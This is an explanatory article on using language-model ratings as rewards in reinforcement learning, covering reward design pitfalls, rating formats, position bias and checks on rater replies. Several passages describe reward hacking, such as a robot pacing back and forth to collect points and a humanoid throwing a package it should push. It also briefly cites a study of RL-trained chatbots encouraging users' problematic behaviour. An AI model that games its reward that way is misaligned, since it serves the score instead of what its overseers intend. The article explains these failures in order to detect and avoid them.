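# Using language-model scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, and checking them against hand-written rewards

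## What it means to replace a reward function with a language model's scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Usually an engineer writes a formula for the reward. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried describing the agent's behaviour to a large language model (a text-generating program of the kind behind ChatGPT), asking how good the behaviour is, and using the answer as the reward.

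### The vocabulary, with a robot crossing a room

Suppose a robot has to get from one door of a room to another, ten steps away. The *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot and the furniture are. An *action* is one thing the robot can do next, here a step in some direction. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in each state. One attempt to cross the room is an *episode*, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*.

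The *reward function* supplies a number for every step. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as $R(s,a,s')$, because it can depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

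The same sum, started at a later step, is the *reward-to-go* from that step. Learning algorithms search for a policy with the highest possible expected return.

The most direct reward for the crossing is 1 for reaching the far door and 0 for everything else. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a ten-step crossing has a return of $0.99^9$, about 0.91, and a twenty-step crossing about 0.83, so quicker crossings score higher. But early in training, a robot that moves at random may never reach the door, and all its failures earn the same zero, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is a denser reward, such as 1 point for every step that brings the robot closer to the door, so that even a clumsy first attempt gives the algorithm some information.

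The new formula has no penalty for stepping back. A robot that walks straight across collects ten points, or about 9.6 after discounting. A robot that steps forward and back until a 100-step time limit collects fifty, or about 31.9 after discounting, so the formula rewards stepping back and forth much more than crossing. The formula also has no term for keeping the robot off half the floor when someone has just mopped it.

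The *true objective* is what the owner wants, a quick crossing that avoids the wet half. The points formula is a *heuristic reward*, a hand-written approximation to the true objective, usually a weighted sum of quantities that a sensor or simulator can measure. A *rater's score* is a language model's rating of a described step by the robot, such as "7 out of 10". When that score is used in training, it becomes a *reward proxy*, a stand-in for the true objective that can be wrong in ways the formula is not.

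A reward also differs from a judgment of how good an action is. If a table is in the robot's way, the best move may be a sidestep that earns no points and is valuable only for its reward-to-go. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) observed 30 expert practitioners at work and found that they typically treated the reward as a rating of each state-action pair, whereas the algorithm adds rewards up. Asking a language model "how good is this step?" can lead to the same mistake. If the answer already takes future rewards into account, summing the answers along a trajectory counts those rewards many times.

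### Why engineers write rewards by hand, and why they would rather not

Booth and colleagues asked experts to write a reward function for a simple task. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random with probability 0.1 per step. The goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Rewarding only those steps is correct but sparse, and many algorithms learn faster if quenching thirst also earns a reward. If that reward is too large, though, the best policy is to stand by the water and drink. The reward function has only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty, yet 53% of the experts wrote one whose optimal policy departs significantly from what they intended. In a separate survey of 24 experts by the same group, 92% said they had found their most recent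 reward function by trial and error.

Hand-written rewards are easier to get wrong in larger tasks. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 of them used rewards for behaviour that merely tends to accompany good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues' sanity checks for a reward function include whether its ranking of trajectories matches human consensus, whether it omits an outcome that matters, and whether a learned policy can exploit a loophole. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) attributes such loopholes to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, so a stronger algorithm would not remove them.

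*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward design, tested the hand-written rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a suite of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. The researchers scripted two policies, one that hops facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and both scored at least 75% on those rewards. Neither policy was learned, so the high scores are due to the reward formulas alone.

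A language model is attractive because it lets a person state the goal in ordinary words. Turning "Keep off the wet half of the floor" into a formula may take an afternoon, even if the simulator measures wetness.

### Rating, labelling and writing code

A language model can do three different jobs in this process. In *direct rating*, it scores the agent's behaviour during training and the score is the reward. This is simple but can require a lot of computation. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that large reward models are computationally demanding to evaluate in simulators that run many copies of a task in parallel. Their experiments on tabletop manipulation use 50 million steps per training run, spread over 2,048 simulated environments, so a rater that scored every step would have to produce 50 million scores per run.

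*Labelling* moves most of that cost elsewhere. The language model compares pairs of trajectories or texts, engineers fit a smaller reward model to its choices, and the smaller model supplies the rewards. The fit usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a number $r$ such that the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes reward models of this kind as the most common source of rewards when the agent is itself a language model, with people traditionally supplying the preferences. Replacing those people with a language model gives reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). According to the *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025), summaries from RLAIF won 71% of comparisons against those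 from supervised fine-tuning, and summaries from human feedback won 73%. For dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Control tasks are harder because their trajectories are lists of numbers or images. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes two systems that address this. LLM4PG turns the numbers into prose and then asks for preferences. RL-VLM-F has a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, compare pictures against a written goal.

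A language model can instead *write reward code*, a program that then computes the rewards without the model. In *Eureka*, the best-known example, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a description of the task, and requested 16 candidate reward programs at a time. They trained an agent on each program and returned statistics about the best one to GPT-4 for revision, over five rounds. The resulting rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. However, Eureka needs a trusted measure of success from the designer to choose the best candidate, which Cardenoso and Caarls identify as its key limitation.

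The Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues, a successor to Eureka, selects candidate reward functions by having a vision-language model examine recordings of the trained agents. In one task, a humanoid was supposed to push a package to a target. It threw the package when trained with Eureka's reward, but pushed it when trained with the Reward Design Agent's. Across four such whole-body tasks, the Reward Design Agent scored an average of 0.70 for how well behaviour matched the instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for hand-written rewards, although Eureka succeeded slightly more often. Another language model assigned these scores, so the result depends on how well that model rates behaviour.

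A finished reward program written by a language model is in effect a heuristic reward that engineers can read, test and run with little compute. If the model instead provides ratings or labels directly, engineers have no formula to inspect, and trusting the reward means trusting the model's judgements.

### The first experiments with direct rating

Direct rating goes back to *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The rater was a version of GPT-3 that is now obsolete, so the accuracy figures are outdated, but the design is still worth knowing. Each prompt joined four pieces of text: a description of the task, the user's objective (as examples or as a definition), an account of what the agent had done, and a question asking whether this satisfied the objective. A small hand-written parser turned "Yes" into a reward of 1 and "No" into 0, which any standard reinforcement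 learning algorithm could then use.

The experiments covered three tasks. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, here the agent, accepts or rejects the split. The user's objective was a threshold, such as rejecting any offer under 30%. The matrix games were four classic games from game theory, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the objective was a named concept, such as equality or greatest total welfare, given without examples. In Deal or No Deal, two agents bargain over books, hats and balls for up to 100 turns. For this task, the language model received three examples of the style the user wanted, such as stubborn or competitive.

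For each task the researchers wrote a ground-truth reward and kept it for evaluation only. That let them measure both how often the reward labels were right during training and how often the trained agent did what the user wanted:

| Task | Labels right, baseline | Labels right, GPT-3 | Agent right, baseline | Agent right, GPT-3 | Agent right, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
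| Matrix games | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The baseline is a small classifier that learned from the same examples as GPT-3, except in the matrix games, where it is GPT-3 without a statement of the objective. The results are averages over objectives and three random seeds, and the spread around them is wide (0.80 ± 0.33 for the negotiating agents).

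Label accuracy does not determine how well the trained agent performs. In the matrix games, GPT-3 got only 61% of the labels right, yet 88% of the agents succeeded, because an agent needs to find just one acceptable outcome, while a label counted as wrong if it included any unacceptable one. For the "versatile" negotiating style, the classifier's labels were about as accurate as GPT-3's, but the agents trained on them did much worse. The classifier answered "no" 96% of the time, which was often correct because about 70% of the agent's behaviour was not versatile, but an agent can learn very little from a reward that is nearly always zero.

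Kwon and colleagues also ran a pilot study without a ground-truth reward. Ten people each chose a negotiating style, sometimes one of their own such as "polite", and labelled three example negotiations with short explanations. They later rated how well the resulting agents matched the style, giving them an average of 3.72 out of 5, against 1.56 for agents trained on the same examples with the labels reversed. The sample is small, and agents trained on the opposite style are easy to beat. Still, the study covers the kind of case where one would want a language model as the rater, because there is no ground-truth reward to use instead.

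### What agreement with a heuristic reward can establish

Agreement between a language model's scores and a hand-written reward gives only limited support for training on the scores. We can measure agreement only on tasks that already have a hand-written reward, but the scores are most useful on tasks that don't have one. The hand-written reward also differs from the true objective, so a model that matched it perfectly would reproduce its omissions, and when the two disagree, either could be wrong.

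Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, separated the hand-written reward, the true objective and the language model's judgements in one experiment. The task was LunarLander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad, and Yu added the requirement that it finish on the left half. The hand-written reward was unchanged and had no term for left or right. The true objective subtracted 80 points for finishing on the right without a crash. The rater, a small Gemini model, received the requirement in plain English and ranked descriptions of competing trajectories. Agents trained on the hand-written reward landed in 81% of episodes and finished on the left in 52% of those that did not end in a crash, which is about chance. Agents trained on the rater's rankings finished on the left 99% of the time but landed in only 27% of episodes. Rankings computed from the true objective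 gave 92% landings with the same algorithm, so most of the shortfall seems to come from the rater's judgements. The experiment covered only one task, with five training runs. But if Yu had checked the rater only against the hand-written reward, its preference for the left half, which was its one real advantage, would have looked like noise.

Where no heuristic reward exists, researchers check a language model's scores against something else, such as known answers or human labels. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) used search queries for which the right game was known. On those queries, the language model's relevance scores rose steadily with the position of the right game in the list, though with substantial variation. The paper then used the scores for queries without a known answer, which assumes that the two sets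 of queries are alike. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, compared its rater's verdicts with human labels on 100 trajectories. The two agreed on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness. However, these were reference trajectories, and a learning agent's early attempts may look quite different.

How well a language model's scores agree with reward can depend on which measure of reward they are compared with. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026), language models scored seven possible continuations of a game at each decision. Their scores had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the reward collected over the next 20 steps, but about 0 with the agent's own estimate of how much reward would follow after that (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

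### The order of the checks

A practitioner who wants to train on a language model's scores can go from the cheap checks to the expensive ones:

1. Write down the true objective in plain words, and decide what to compare the scores with: the heuristic reward for a single step, its reward-to-go, or human labels.
2. Collect scores for the actions available in a sample of states, including the clumsy situations that an untrained agent gets into.
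3. Count how many replies contain a complete, valid score. If many do not, the later figures describe only the cases that the model found easy to answer.
4. Measure whether the scores and the reference put the same actions in a similar order.
5. Measure whether they agree on the best few actions, since an agent that picks the top action is unaffected by the order at the bottom.
6. Read the disagreements one by one and work out whether the rater or the heuristic reward is wrong.
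7. Train an agent, on the scores alone or in combination with an existing reward, and judge its behaviour by the true objective.
8. Keep watching during training for reward hacking, in which the agent raises its score in ways that do not serve the true objective.

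## How to obtain scores from a language model

A language model can rank the same actions differently depending on how an engineer prompts it. The engineer decides what information about each action to include in the prompt, whether the model scores actions one at a time or side by side, what format the answer takes, how many times to repeat the question, and whether to query the model during training or beforehand.

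### Turning a state and an action into text

A simulator stores a state as a list of numbers, and someone has to write the code that turns those numbers into words. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) puts fixed text about the rules and the goal first, then the current values with an explanation of each. The paper uses this layout for language models that choose actions, but a model that gives scores needs the same information.

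The prompt must also give the rater information about the action. It can name the action ("fire the left engine"), but then the rater must predict the physical effects. If the simulator allows a trial step, the prompt can describe the state that follows. It can also describe everything that happened until the end of the episode. The rater then doesn't have to predict anything, but a good action followed by mistakes will look like a bad one.

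Yu's descriptions of LunarLander cover the rest of the episode. They give the number of remaining steps, how the episode ended, how often each engine fired, and a few snapshots of the craft's position and movement. They leave out the terms of the hand-written reward, because otherwise the rater could copy them and its agreement with that reward would mean very little.

Descriptions can easily leave out something that matters. For the task of landing on the left half, Yu's first descriptions omitted velocities and whether the legs touched the ground, so a near-landing and a high-speed impact looked much the same. Every agent trained on rankings of these descriptions crashed in every episode. Adding the missing values raised the rater's accuracy on pairs of clearly different crashes from 0.74 to 0.78, but accuracy on pairs of almost equally bad crashes stayed at 0.53, about chance.

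Some environments already produce text that a language model can score. *Motif* (2023) used NetHack, a dungeon game that prints short messages about events, and gave the rater only those messages, as if they were captions. This takes little effort, but the rater gets no information about events that print no message. Both *Motif* and *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) first prompted the rater to write background information about NetHack, which supplies some of the missing context. Images lose information too. *VLAW* (2026), which trains robot policies, reduces each trajectory to 16 video frames before a vision-language model evaluates it, and those frames can miss a brief slip of the gripper.

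### One at a time, in pairs or all together

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) defines the usual formats. In pointwise rating, the model gives each item a number on a fixed scale, and sorting the numbers produces a ranking. In pairwise rating, the model picks the better of two items, and a vote or tournament combines the choices. In listwise rating, it orders the whole set in one reply. The formats differ a great deal in cost:

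| Format | Calls for K actions | K = 8 | K = 8, each comparison in two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | K | 8 | 8 (nothing to reorder) |
| Pairwise, all pairs | K(K − 1)/2 | 28 | 56 |
| Pairwise, against one reference action | K − 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Listwise | 1 | 1 | 2 |

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained language models on tasks whose answers a program cannot check. It tried the pairwise version that takes less compute, with a randomly chosen candidate as the reference, and also tried judging candidates in threes. The trained models did better on hard prompts the more judgements the rater made. On the other prompts, the benefit mostly levelled off at pairwise comparison.

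Here is a complete listwise prompt, written as an illustration for the robot that has to cross a room:

```
A robot is crossing a room from the west door to the east door.
Goal: reach the east door in as few steps as possible, without
stepping on wet floor or bumping into furniture.
```

The room is a grid, with columns numbered 0 to 10 from west to east and rows numbered 1 to 4 from north to south. The west door is at column 0, row 2, the table is at column 5, row 2, and the east door is at column 10, row 2. The floor is wet in all of rows 3 and 4. The robot is now at column 4, row 2.

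Possible next steps:
A. east, to column 5, row 2
B. south, to column 4, row 3
C. north, to column 4, row 1
D. west, to column 3, row 2

Consider how well each step sets up the rest of the crossing.
Order the steps from best to worst. Steps of equal merit share
a group. Use each letter once. Answer in JSON only, for example
{"ranking": [["X"], ["Y", "Z"]]}
```

A good reply would be:

```
{"ranking": [["C"], ["D"], ["A", "B"]]}
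```

Stepping north gets the robot around the table, stepping west wastes time, and the other two steps break a rule. A separate check is needed to establish whether a program can read such replies reliably.

A learning algorithm needs numbers, and a simple way to get them from a ranking is to count wins. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if action $i$ ranks above action $j$, −1 if it ranks below, and 0 if they tie. Yu credits each item with its average result against the others:

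$$A_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij}$$

In the example, C beats all three alternatives and gets 1. D beats two and loses to one, so it gets 1/3. A and B tie with each other and lose to the other two, so each gets −2/3. These scores compare actions within one state. They are not rewards to add up along a trajectory, because the question in the prompt covers the rest of the crossing.

Counting wins also discards the size of the differences between outcomes. Yu's example is a gamble that gains 1 point nine times out of ten and loses 20 points otherwise. Its average is −1.1, so a safe action worth 0 is better, but the gamble wins 90% of the comparisons between single outcomes. A ranking of outcomes will therefore understate rare disasters.

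### Scoring and ranking the same landings

Yu tested whether a language model is better at scoring descriptions of what an agent did or at comparing them. The trajectories came from LunarLander agents at five stages of training. Yu chose 279 moments at which several trajectories from the same starting state were still in progress, and described what happened in each from then on. This gave 2,046 descriptions and 6,792 pairs of descriptions from the same moment.

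The raters were two of Google's Gemini models, 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger 3.5 Flash. Both received the same instructions, which were to land gently and upright on the pad, use little fuel, and not crash or leave the area. Each model scored every description from 0 to 10, ranked all the descriptions from each moment (shown in two different orders, with ties allowed), and directly compared three pairs per moment (each shown in both orders). A pair counted as correct if the rater put the same description first as the reference did, which was the discounted reward-to-go under the hand-written reward. A tie counted as half correct, so guessing would score 0.5.

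| | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from scores | 0.571 | 0.553 |
| Accuracy from rankings | 0.643 | 0.657 |
| Accuracy from direct comparisons (823 pairs) | 0.652 | 0.660 |
| Pairs with equal scores | 47% | 50% |

In an experiment that cost less than $12, ranking was more accurate than scoring by 7.2 percentage points for Flash-Lite (95% interval 5.5 to 9.0) and by 10.5 for Flash (8.5 to 12.5). None of the accuracies is high, partly because the raters' disagreements with the hand-written reward were sometimes reasonable. When two descriptions were nearly equal in reward-to-go, every format was close to chance. The advantage of comparing appeared in the clearer cases, where it was 10 to 15 points.

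The stronger model, Flash, produced slightly better rankings than Flash-Lite but slightly worse scores. Yu had predicted that a stronger rater would narrow the gap between rankings and scores, and attributes the opposite result to polarised scores. Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, together almost half of the total. It was in effect sorting landings into failures and successes, which is a defensible way to answer "how well does this achieve the goal?" but doesn't show which of two failures came closer. Flash could have declared ties in its rankings too, but did so for only 2.7% of pairs. Its rankings were also more consistent across the two orders than Flash-Lite's (0.87 against 0.74).

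Ties cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the weaker model, Flash-Lite, produced nearly as many. If each tie counts as half correct, the published figures imply that Flash-Lite was right on about 63% of the pairs to which it gave different scores, and Flash on only about 61%. One possible reason is that when scores cluster at the two ends of the scale, a landing scored at the wrong end is ranked wrongly against every landing at the other end.

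An earlier experiment in *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had the opposite result. It compared the two formats on summaries and chatbot replies. For all ten raters tested, scores from 1 to 10 agreed with human preferences more often than direct choices between two texts did. With the largest Llama 3.1 model, agreement was 79% for scores and 73% for direct choices on summaries, and 82% and 60% on harmlessness. The paper suggests that pairwise prompts are harder for the model to handle because they are longer.

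The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The language models that He and colleagues used as raters are much older, and their pairwise choices depended heavily on which text came first. The paper also gives no rule for equal scores, and if He and colleagues left out tied pairs, they tested the scores only on the easier cases. Yu's experiment is more relevant to descriptions of trajectories, but it covers only one task and one family of models. A test on a few hundred pairs is small enough to run before settling on a format.

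### Whole numbers and token probabilities

Scores bunch together in other tasks too. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had language models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used a broad part of the scale, while two Qwen3 models scored most solutions near 10, especially the larger one. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found inflated scores and frequent ties. The rate at which the better of two responses got the higher score rose a lot, to as much as 92.6%, when ties counted as correct. Agreement figures for scores are therefore hard to interpret unless we know how ties were counted.

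The numerals on a rating scale can change a model's scores even when the scale's meaning stays the same. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numerals and found that 14.2% of ratings differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from those on an ordinary five-point scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20.

A finer score is available inside the model. A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and before it writes each one, it computes a probability for every possible token. Normally the program keeps only the digit that comes out. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) follows earlier work in using the *expected score* instead, which weights every possible score $y$ by its probability $p(y)$:

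$$s = \sum_{y} p(y)\, y$$

Suppose the model gives one action a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another action a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 7 for both. The expected scores are 7.4 and 5.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason why a model's scores contradict its own comparisons. (One practical snag is that some models write "10" as two tokens, so a scale from 1 to 9 is easier to work with.)

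The benefit of using the probabilities varies. *JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines the outputs of several raters into one score, reached an average rank correlation with its reference of 0.263 using only the printed scores, 0.310 using only the probability-based scores, and 0.367 using both. It recommends that anyone who publishes such scores state the range, the extraction rule, and whether the score came from the printed digit or the probabilities.

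The same idea works for a yes-or-no question such as "Does this step help the robot cross?" The score can be the probability of "Yes", or the difference

$$s = P(\text{Yes}) - P(\text{No}).$$

If "Yes" and "No" together have all the probability, the difference $P(\text{Yes}) - P(\text{No})$ equals $2P(\text{Yes}) - 1$ and ranks the actions in the same order as $P(\text{Yes})$ alone. If other words have some of the probability, the order can change. For example, an action with 0.50 for "Yes" and 0.10 for "No" has a difference of 0.40, while an action with 0.55 and 0.45 has a difference of 0.10. The first action ranks higher by the difference, even though its $P(\text{Yes})$ is lower. The total probability of other words is worth checking, because a large value suggests that the model is not answering the question as asked.

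Kwon and colleagues' parser turned each answer into a 1 or a 0, which hides the difference between a confident "Yes" and a marginal one. Robotics researchers now use that difference. *TOPReward* (2026) shows a vision-language model a video of the robot so far, asks whether the robot has completed the instruction, and bases the reward on the probability of the token "True". The researchers chose that word because it separated successes from failures most clearly. They also found that formatting the prompt as a chat can make the rewards substantially worse. In *VLAW*, the rater labeled too many failures as successes when it simply answered yes or no. The researchers then accepted a trajectory as successful only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of false successes.

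These methods require access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. They are also less useful when the model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning has often already led to a single number.

### Repeated calls and shuffled order

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, raters scored each response ten times, and at least a fifth of the scores differed from the most frequent one. The mean of $n$ independent scores estimates the expected score with a random error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If single scores typically vary by one point, the error is about 0.3 points after ten calls and 0.13 after 64. If token probabilities are available, the expected score can be computed from a single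 call.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* averaged 64 calls per solution for its two GPT-OSS raters, then repeated this with two other wordings of the prompt. The level of the scores changed, but the rankings correlated above 0.9 with one another. The exact wording of the prompt may therefore matter less than expected when scores are averaged.

Averaging identical calls does not reduce *position bias*, a tendency to favour an item because of its place in the prompt. This bias varies widely between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed models pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the win share of the answer shown first departed from one half. The departure was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, or a split of about 69 to 31.

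Position bias can even change direction from one task to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the same model favoured the later item. In the 329 cases where swapping the items exposed a bias, it chose the later item both times in 273 and the earlier one both times in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the later item more strongly, choosing it both times in 794 of 908 such cases and the earlier one both times in only 1, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. A correction measured on one task may therefore be wrong for another.

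Position effects also occur in longer lists, and even when the model scores items against a list of criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a fixed order of criteria with rankings from a balanced set of orders. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. The rater with the least overall bias still changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts, because a bias that averages out across many prompts can still affect each one. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, similarly concluded that giving every position equal exposure in product recommendations does not necessarily make individual rankings consistent.

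Position bias is probably a particular problem when a language model rates actions. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality, and the actions available in one state often differ by only a fraction of a second of engine thrust. Simulators also number their actions, and if the prompt always lists them in that order, a model that favours the first item would systematically favour action 0.

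Shuffling the order of presentation counters position bias. Yu proves that, in that paper's learning method, position bias does not change the average update as long as the order does not depend on the actions. The bias still adds random error. For pairs, one can ask the model in both orders and record a tie when the answers conflict. For lists, one can average the ranks from several random orders, which also shows how stable the ranking is.

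### The rater's size and the wording of the criterion

Larger models usually make better raters. *DriveRX* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had three people and several language models score 300 answers to questions about driving scenes, using the same written criteria. The correlation with the average human score was 0.50 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 0.81 for the 72-billion-parameter version, and 0.83 for GPT-4o. *DriveRX* used the 72-billion-parameter model for its rewards because it was nearly as good as GPT-4o and avoided the fees for a commercial model. These models are now old, so the gap between sizes is more informative than the absolute figures.

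A larger model is not always better at scoring. In experiments by He and colleagues, moving from 7 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2 family raised the scores' agreement with people on summaries from 67% to 75%, but in the Gemma 2 family, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions both reached 75%. The stronger of Yu's raters was also worse at scoring.

The criterion also affects how closely two sets of scores agree. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used language models to score chatbot replies to simulated users, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescore 3,300 of the replies. One prompt asked how satisfied a particular user would be and gave a single sentence about what that user wanted to hear. Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores was 0.44 on this vague criterion. It was 0.75 on a more concrete criterion, which in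 most cases was how strongly the reply encouraged the user's problematic behaviour. The two scores were within one point of each other on 82% of replies for the concrete criterion and 12% for the vague one.

This comparison overstates the effect of wording, because the first rater also changed, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for the vague criterion to GPT-4.1-mini for the concrete one. A third criterion allows a fairer comparison, because GPT-4.1-mini and Claude scored both it and the concrete one. It measured how far a reply tried to dissuade the user (or, in political conversations, how neutral it was), and the tau between the two raters was 0.61, compared with 0.75 for the concrete criterion. But only 16% of these scores were within one point of each other. The two models put the replies in a fairly similar order but used the scale very differently, which is another reason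 to rely on the order of the scores rather than their level.

Eshuijs and colleagues also scored 150 replies themselves on the concrete criterion, because two models can agree and both be wrong. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking matched theirs about as well as their rankings matched one another (0.83 against 0.82), but it rated replies less harmful than they did in two of the three settings.

For a control task, this suggests asking about things that the description contains. "Is the craft upright, slow and above the pad?" leaves less to interpretation than "How good is this situation?" Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, applied this approach to the vague idea of a safe reply. They had GPT-4 generate 400 specific rules, kept the 100 that overlapped least, and trained a classifier to pick, for each prompt and pair of replies, the five relevant rules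 on which the replies differed most. A language model scored both replies from 0 to 1 on each of the five rules, and the reply with the higher average became the preferred one. The drawback is that the designer is again choosing terms and weights, as with a hand-written reward, and can leave something out.

### Asking during training or beforehand

The last choice is when to query the rater. A rater used during training evaluates what the agent is doing, including behaviour that nobody anticipated. The cost depends mostly on the number of queries. In Yu's runs with a language model, the rater ranked groups of up to eight trajectories every 20 steps. A million-step run then needs roughly 6,000 rankings instead of a million separate scores. A run of that length cost about $5.

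In a separate test with computed labels in place of a language model, Yu examined how best to use a small number of comparisons. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, comparing all pairs of trajectories at every tenth step used about 10% of the possible labels and kept 99% of the final return. Pairing the trajectories at random at every step and comparing each pair once used more labels, about 15%, but kept only 81%. It seems better to compare all pairs at a few steps than to compare a few pairs at every step.

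The alternative is to collect labels first and train a small reward model on them. *Motif* did this for NetHack. The language model compared pairs of game messages, a program searched each reply for the verdict, and a small reward model learned from the verdicts. *Motif* then set low rewards to zero, since these mostly reflected the language model's mistakes, and reduced the reward for messages that the agent had already triggered in the same episode. After that, the agent could train without further calls to the language model. Li and colleagues likewise used their rule-based labels to train a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

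Distillation averages out some of the rater's random errors but keeps its consistent ones, and the small model may also fail to learn the labels. Yu trained reward models on error-free comparisons, computed from the true returns. The reward model reproduced 99% of the comparisons in HalfCheetah but only 70% in LunarLander, so it can make many errors even when the rater makes none. This is easy to measure by holding back some of the labels and testing the small model on them.

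A small model can also give inaccurate rewards once the agent reaches situations that the labels do not cover. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) therefore combined the two approaches. Its system, ONI, has a language model label the agent's experience during training and keeps updating a small reward model with the new labels. The small model provides rewards quickly, and the new labels cover situations the agent has recently reached.

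## Checking that the replies can be read as scores

A program has to turn each of the rater's replies into numbers before anyone can compare the scores with a heuristic reward. Some replies fail at this stage, and these failures are easy to count. The rater may answer in prose, leave out an action, or give a 12 on a scale that ends at 10.

### Five checks and their rates

Suppose the rater must score the robot's four possible steps, A to D, from 0 to 10 in a single reply. A good reply would be `{"A": 2, "B": 1, "C": 9, "D": 4}`. A program can run five checks on it:

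| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The reply parses | "C is clearly best, because the table blocks A." |
| Every action has exactly one score | `{"A": 2, "C": 9, "D": 4}` |
| All scores lie in range | `{"A": 2, "B": 1, "C": 12, "D": 4}` |
| Repeated calls agree | C gets a 9 in one call and a 3 in the next |
| The scores are not all equal | `{"A": 7, "B": 7, "C": 7, "D": 7}` |

Each check needs its own rate, because the remedies differ. If 970 of 1,000 replies parse, 950 of those are complete, and 940 of those stay in range, the *usable-reply rate* is 94%. This is the share of calls that yield a complete, valid score without repair or retry. (Some parsers silently keep only the last value when an action appears twice, so the program should look for duplicates in the raw text.)

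The last two checks apply to usable replies. A rater that always returns four 7s has a usable-reply rate of 100%, but an agent can learn nothing from its scores, and their rank correlation with any reward is undefined. Equal scores can be correct for a given state or result from a coarse scale, so the rate of equal scores across many states is more informative than any single reply.

Parsing failures are hard to predict. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested models' replies in JSON, XML and YAML, three common formats for structured text. On school mathematics problems, Claude 3 Haiku's replies failed to parse 60% of the time in JSON and never in YAML. On medical diagnosis, its replies failed to parse 0.1% of the time in JSON and 87% in YAML. Newer models can fail too. In *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-27B reasoned and answered inside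 a JSON object on a simple letter puzzle, and 18% of its replies failed to parse.

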